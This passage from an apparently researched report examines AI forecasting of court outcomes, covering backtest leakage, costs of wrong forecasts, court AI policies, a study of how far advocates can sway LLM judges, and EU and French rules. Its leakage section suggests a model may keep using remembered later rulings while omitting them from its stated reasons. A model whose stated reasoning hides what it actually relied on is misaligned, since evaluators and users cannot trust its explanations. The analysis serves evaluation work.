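| Task and measure | Plain prompt | Date limit in prompt | TimeSPEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court cases: leakage rate | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Court cases: Brier score (lower is better) | 0.205 | 0.201 | 0.228 |
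| Salaries: leakage rate | 24.0% | 16.9% | 6.0% |
| Salaries: relative error (lower is better) | 0.256 | 0.344 | 0.379 |
| Shares: leakage rate | 17.1% | 3.4% | 0.1% |
| Shares: rank correlation (higher is better) | 0.543 | 0.523 | 0.167 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that predicting court cases involves little leakage, because the reasons rest on precedents and judicial philosophy that were known years earlier. But their measure covers only the reasons the model writes down. A model that has learned how the Court ruled on abortion in 2022 could choose the right winner, justify the choice entirely with older precedents, and still have a measured leakage rate of zero.

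The results for shares suggest that such hidden leakage happens. The date limit cut the leakage rate from 17.1% to 3.4%, but the correlation barely fell, from 0.543 to 0.523. If the model had stopped using what it had learned about the pandemic, its ranking should have become much worse, as TimeSPEC's did. More likely, the model continued to use that knowledge but mostly stopped mentioning it.

For the court cases, the Brier scores are better evidence of recall than the leakage rates. If petitioners won two thirds of the cases, giving every petitioner a 67% chance would score about 0.22. Claude Sonnet 4 scored only slightly better than that with either prompt, whereas a model that freely used remembered rulings should have scored much closer to zero. Hidden recall therefore probably had a limited effect on this test. The far higher agreement in the study by Zheng and colleagues may be due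 to newer models, older cases or more specific questions. Whether recall distorts a backtest seems to depend on the model, the cases and the prompt, and a low leakage rate in the stated reasons doesn't rule out such distortion.

Stillwell and Harrington avoided the problem by testing only on cases decided after a model's training had ended. But a Supreme Court term takes about nine months and produces fewer than sixty decisions, and developers have usually released stronger models by the time it ends. For the models available in late 2026, the first full term of cases decided after their training will end in the summer of 2027.

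## Use by lawyers and courts, and the rules that apply

Litigants, funders, court staff and judges could all use the same forecast, but a mistake harms each of them in a different way, and the law also treats them differently.

### What a wrong forecast costs

Suppose a worker would receive £30,000 if a dismissal claim succeeded and would spend £4,000 on it, win or lose. A model estimates a 60% chance of winning, so the claim's expected value is 0.6 × £30,000 − £4,000, or £14,000, and the worker turns down the employer's offer of £10,000. If the true chance is 30%, the expected value is only £5,000, and refusing the offer was a mistake.

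Underestimates are harder to notice than overestimates. If the model predicts a 10% chance of winning and the true chance is 60%, suing appears to lose £1,000 on average, and the worker drops a claim worth £14,000 on average. Nobody finds out how the tribunal would have ruled, and the mistake doesn't lower the model's measured accuracy, which covers only cases that reach a decision.

A litigation funder, which pays for lawsuits in return for a share of the winnings, can absorb a wrong prediction about one case. If it backs 100 claims and a model gives each a 60% chance of winning, good and bad luck will largely cancel out. But if the model is overconfident by 15 percentage points, the funder will win about 45 claims instead of 60. Calibration therefore matters more to a funder than any single prediction. A funder can also decline every case on which the model is unsure, which a worker with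 one claim can't do.

When court staff use a program to sort cases, the harm from an error depends on what they are sorting. Staff can move an inheritance dispute that the program filed under contract law, but if it wrongly marks a complaint as inadmissible and a busy official agrees, the applicant may lose without anyone examining the merits.

When a judge follows a wrong suggestion, the mistake harms a person who didn't choose the software. In the Taiwanese benchmark, a predicted prison term counted as close if it was within three months of the real one. That tolerance is reasonable for comparing models, but if a judge followed such a prediction, the defendant could serve up to three extra months in prison.

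### Announced and deployed systems

Lawyers can already buy outcome-prediction products. Stiglitz quotes the advertising of three American companies. Lex Machina offers to help users "predict outcomes", Pre/Dicta promises to tailor motions to the "likelihood of a favorable outcome", and Trellis sells analytics on individual judges. These advertisements are not evidence that the products are accurate on pending cases.

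Some lawyers use AI to predict what judges will ask. *Barrett Says Supreme Court Avoiding AI Over Security Concerns* (Fischer, 2026) reports that Neal Katyal prepared for the US Supreme Court's tariffs case with a model from the legal AI company Harvey, trained on 25 years of the Court's papers. Katyal said it predicted the justices' questions "almost verbatim". His account covers only one case and leaves out how many predicted questions the justices never asked. Justice Amy Coney Barrett said in May 2026 that the Court itself does not use AI because it would be insecure.

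China has gone much further in official policy. In December 2022, its Supreme People's Court issued opinions that support software for showing judges similar cases and warning them when a ruling departs from those cases. They forbid AI to decide cases in place of a judge, however advanced the technology becomes, and allow AI output only as a reference. The opinions don't show how often judges see such warnings or change a draft because of them.

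In December 2025, South Korea's Supreme Court adopted a staged Judicial AI Roadmap whose tasks include improving the sentencing system and assessing the risk of reoffending. Choi and Oh (2026), in *Governing adjudication with AI*, reviewed the Korean research on judgment prediction and found that lawyers and engineers had worked almost entirely separately. They found no study written jointly by an engineer and a jurist, and no legal study that evaluated a Korean model.

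Choi and Oh want the courts to start with simple, interpretable models and software that shows how much each feature contributed to a prediction. That would help expose shortcuts, such as relying on the court's location, but it would not show that the model had applied the law correctly. They also want datasets to separate guilt, the applicable provision and the sentence. TopJudge, the Chinese system that predicts linked parts of a verdict, has no separate step for guilt, so a court that adopted its design would be using software that presupposes a conviction.

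### Do people follow the forecast?

Stiglitz cites an experiment by Chen and Niblett (2025) in which forecasts of legal outcomes brought people's beliefs about a case closer together. This matters because disagreement about the odds can prevent a settlement.

Suppose the worker now estimates the chance of winning at 70%, the employer estimates it at 40%, and each would spend £4,000 on a hearing. The worker expects to gain £17,000 from the hearing, net of costs, and the employer expects to lose £16,000, including costs, so no settlement suits both. If both accept a forecast of 55%, any payment between £12,500 and £20,500 looks better to both than a hearing.

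They would be just as likely to settle if the forecast were wrong. If the true chance were 20%, a hearing would cost the employer £10,000 on average, which is less than the smallest payment in that range. A higher settlement rate is therefore weak evidence that a forecast is accurate.

Judges might also defer to a forecast. In March 2026, Chief Justice John Roberts said that ruling against a confident prediction might take "a great deal of courage". Testing this concern would take an experiment, in which researchers could give judges the same file with opposite suggestions and count how many rulings change.

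If judges defer to a model's predictions, its accuracy becomes hard to measure. Suppose the predictions match 70% of the rulings judges would make without seeing them. If judges who see the predictions adopt them in a third of the other cases, agreement would rise to 80% without any improvement in the model. To measure the model's accuracy, a court would have to record some predictions without showing them to the judge.

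#### AI judges and better advocates

If a language model suggests the decision, it also matters how easily arguments can sway it. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) tested this at Maynooth University and University College Dublin. They used 15 appeals that had divided the judges, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. The American appeals came from the collection Blair-Stanek and Van Durme had used to test whether models contradict themselves.

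Four language models acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 arguments. For each trial, a program drew a case and two arguments from different advocates, one for each side. Then 20 model set-ups decided who should win. The advocates were assigned to sides at random, so each should win about half the time if the quality of its arguments makes no difference.

The table shows how often the stronger advocate won before five of these judges. The ranges cover two versions of the test, one in which the advocates saw only the facts and the legal question, and one in which they also saw a summary of the arguments from the real case.

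| Model acting as judge | Average over all pairs of advocates | Strongest against weakest advocate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60–61% | 66–67% |
| GPT-5.1 | 60–61% | 68–72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60–61% | 73–75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 69–70% | 84–85% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, without reasoning | 69–70% | 90–91% |

Across all 20 set-ups, the average ranged from 58% to about 70%. Part of that is noise, because the measure counts any departure from an even split as persuasion. With about 100 trials per pair of advocates, a judge that ignored the arguments would still average about 54%. But noise can't explain the 90%, and all the results were statistically significant.

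For every larger model, access to the real lawyers' arguments changed the average by less than three percentage points. This access should have narrowed the gap if the stronger advocates had won mainly by finding points that the weaker ones missed, so the result suggests that presentation mattered too.

A low score is not always good, because a model may seem firm when it can't tell a strong argument from a weak one and is choosing by something irrelevant, such as their order. Suttle and Lillis raise this problem and report signs of it in some models.

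Better advocates also help their clients before human judges, and argument should matter most in closely divided appeals. The percentages may be much lower in routine disputes, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier. Even so, the problem is serious for a worker who writes a claim alone while the employer has a lawyer or better software. Suttle and Lillis propose making persuadability a standard measure for legal AI (*Study: AI judges risk being too persuadable*, Scottish Legal News, 2026). This would be useful because none of the benchmarks described so far tests the same case with a better and a worse advocate.

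### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, passed in 2024, imposes duties on AI systems that it classes as high-risk. These include systems meant to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular case. *Recital 61* of the Act gives the risks of bias, error and opacity as reasons. The European Commission's AI Act Service Desk's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* provides examples:

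| What the system does for a court | Classification |
|---|---|
| Drafts a judgment or its reasoning from the file | High-risk |
| Suggests text for a decision, based on the outcomes of similar cases | High-risk |
| Selects precedents by analysing the facts, and suggests how they apply | High-risk |
| Recommends whether a case is admissible, beyond technical checks | High-risk, even if staff review it |
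| Sorts claims by type, such as contract or inheritance | Exempt, as a narrow or preparatory task |
| Checks a judge's draft for factual questions it leaves out | Exempt, if it suggests no answers |
| Assigns cases by judges' specialisation and workload | Outside the category |

The dividing line is sensible because it roughly follows how much harm an error could do. The examples don't include a Chinese-style warning that a draft departs from similar cases. Like the exempt check, this warning comes after the judge has written a draft, but it would probably be high-risk because it concerns the outcome itself.

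The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give the same examples and also include systems that help arbitrators in the category, provided the outcome has legal effects for the parties. The result need only bind one side, such as the trader in some consumer schemes. Mediation usually falls outside the category because the parties are free to reject the result. Criminal courts also count as law enforcement authorities under the Act, so a tool that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending can be high-risk under the law enforcement heading too.

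The law firm Cuatrecasas (2026) explains that lawyers' own tools are outside the justice category because lawyers don't act on behalf of a judicial authority, though it notes that the guidelines are not binding. A company could therefore sell the same model to a law firm without these duties, but to a court only with them. One reason for the difference is that a judge's decision binds both sides, whereas an opponent can contest a lawyer's argument. However, the distinction doesn't protect a worker who drops a good claim because of a bad forecast.

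#### A later start

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation of 8 July 2026 (published on EUR-Lex) moved the date for court systems to 2 December 2027. It cites the delay in technical standards as one reason. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists only one finished standard, on quality management.

Systems on the market before the new date are exempt from the new duties unless their design changes significantly. Under the Act as passed in 2024, however, systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The exemption gives providers a reason to leave old systems alone, even though models lose accuracy as law and wording change. A provider that retrains a model on recent cases would lose the exemption if retraining counts as a significant design change.

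#### Would the published tests be enough?

The EU AI Act sets no minimum accuracy score. Article 9 requires providers to test a system against measures and thresholds that they defined in advance and that suit its purpose. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the provider must state in the instructions for use. Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much.

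Most of the scores reported for judgment prediction would be poor evidence of compliance. A system that recommends which applications a court should reject has to work on applications, but a score on the facts sections of finished judgments doesn't measure how well it does so. For a system that helps a judge after a hearing, the mismatch is smaller because the evidence is already in the file, but some mismatch remains.

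A suitable test would use the documents the court has at the time of use and record the system's output before the decision. It would report calibration and errors for each type of case and group of people. For a language model, it would also repeat the same question and vary the quality of the arguments. JURI SAYS comes closest to meeting the timing requirements, but its accuracy of 65 to 68% hardly seems appropriate for recommending a ruling.

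The draft guidelines also point to 2025 amendments to the EU's rules on consumer disputes handled outside the courts. Under these amendments, the parties must be told if automated means play a part in the decision, and they can ask for a human to review the outcome. Both safeguards apply even if the software doesn't count as AI.

### France's ban on profiling judges

France regulates the use of data rather than the quality of the system. Article 33 of its justice reform law of March 2019 forbids reusing the identity of judges or court clerks to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict their professional practices. Offenders face up to five years in prison. A service like Trellis's judge analytics would probably be illegal there.

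The law keeps forecasts from using the judge's identity, which may help predict a decision but is not a legal ground for one. It doesn't make the remaining forecasts more reliable, since a company can still sell a bad forecast that doesn't name a judge. It also doesn't stop research on differences between judges, as the French custody study shows.

### Effects on the law itself

Stiglitz expects two main benefits from accurate prediction. People who know how a court would rule can obey the law before any dispute arises, and those already in a dispute can settle it more cheaply. Courts would then have more time for cases whose outcome is uncertain.

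The first benefit requires forecasts based on information available to people when they act. Stiglitz's model outperformed a simple baseline because it used the oral argument, which takes place long after the events in dispute. It was also right in 90% of the cases decided in June, which Stiglitz attributes partly to predictable ideological divisions. Someone who can predict a 6–3 vote from the makeup of the Court still hasn't learned a rule to follow. The model found criminal procedure the hardest area to predict, although people accused of crimes have the greatest need to know the law. However, the test included only 56 cases, so rankings of legal areas are very uncertain.

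Stiglitz also warns that because models learn from old decisions, they would discourage the lawsuits that change the law. Before *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 ruling against segregated schools, even Thurgood Marshall, who argued the case, doubted that a majority would overrule the precedent that allowed segregation. A model trained on earlier rulings would probably have predicted defeat. Marshall's side went ahead despite his doubts, so Stiglitz expects legal change to slow rather than stop. The greater loss may come from ordinary cases in which a judge would have found that a precedent didn't apply because of some small difference. People who bring those cases usually want money and have little reason to pursue a claim with a poor forecast.

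When a case settles, the court also gives no public reasons for the outcome. If many more parties settle, there will be fewer judicial opinions for later litigants to rely on and for training models.

As a remedy, Stiglitz suggests that courts control the information used to make forecasts. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., names the judges about two months before argument, partly to encourage settlement, while some other appeals courts name them only on the morning of argument. Courts could also leave opinions unsigned or, like the EU's Court of Justice, publish no dissents. These measures would hinder human forecasters too. They would also make it harder for the public to hold individual judges to their earlier reasoning, which seems a large loss just to weaken a model.

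Christopher Markou of the University of Nottingham objects to outcome prediction even if it is accurate and unbiased. According to the summary in Legal Theory Blog's *Markou on Judged in Advance* (2026), Markou argues that law depends on people acting first and courts judging later, with public reasons. Markou argues that once forecasts guide which cases people bring and settle, prediction comes before judgment in practice, and managing expectations replaces giving reasons. Markou sees this as a loss of freedom.

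Lawyers have always advised clients on their chances, so the argument needs some difference between their advice and a model's, which could be scale. Lawyers may disagree about a novel claim, and one of them may take it to court, while a widely used model would give everyone the same low number. A forecast can keep a case out of court whether or not it is right, so in this respect Markou's concern applies to today's weak forecasts as well as to better ones.

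When told of an AI system that predicted Supreme Court rulings with a very high success rate, Justice Sonia Sotomayor said in April 2026 that it "shows we're way too predictable", according to the *Washington Examiner* article "Sonia Sotomayor says AI foreseeing Supreme Court rulings". She feared that the justices might not be open enough to new ideas. A high success rate alone doesn't show that, since always predicting reversal is also right most of the time. Courts that apply clear rules consistently should also be predictable. Her concern would have more support if forecasts depended mainly on which justices were voting and hardly changed with the law or the arguments.
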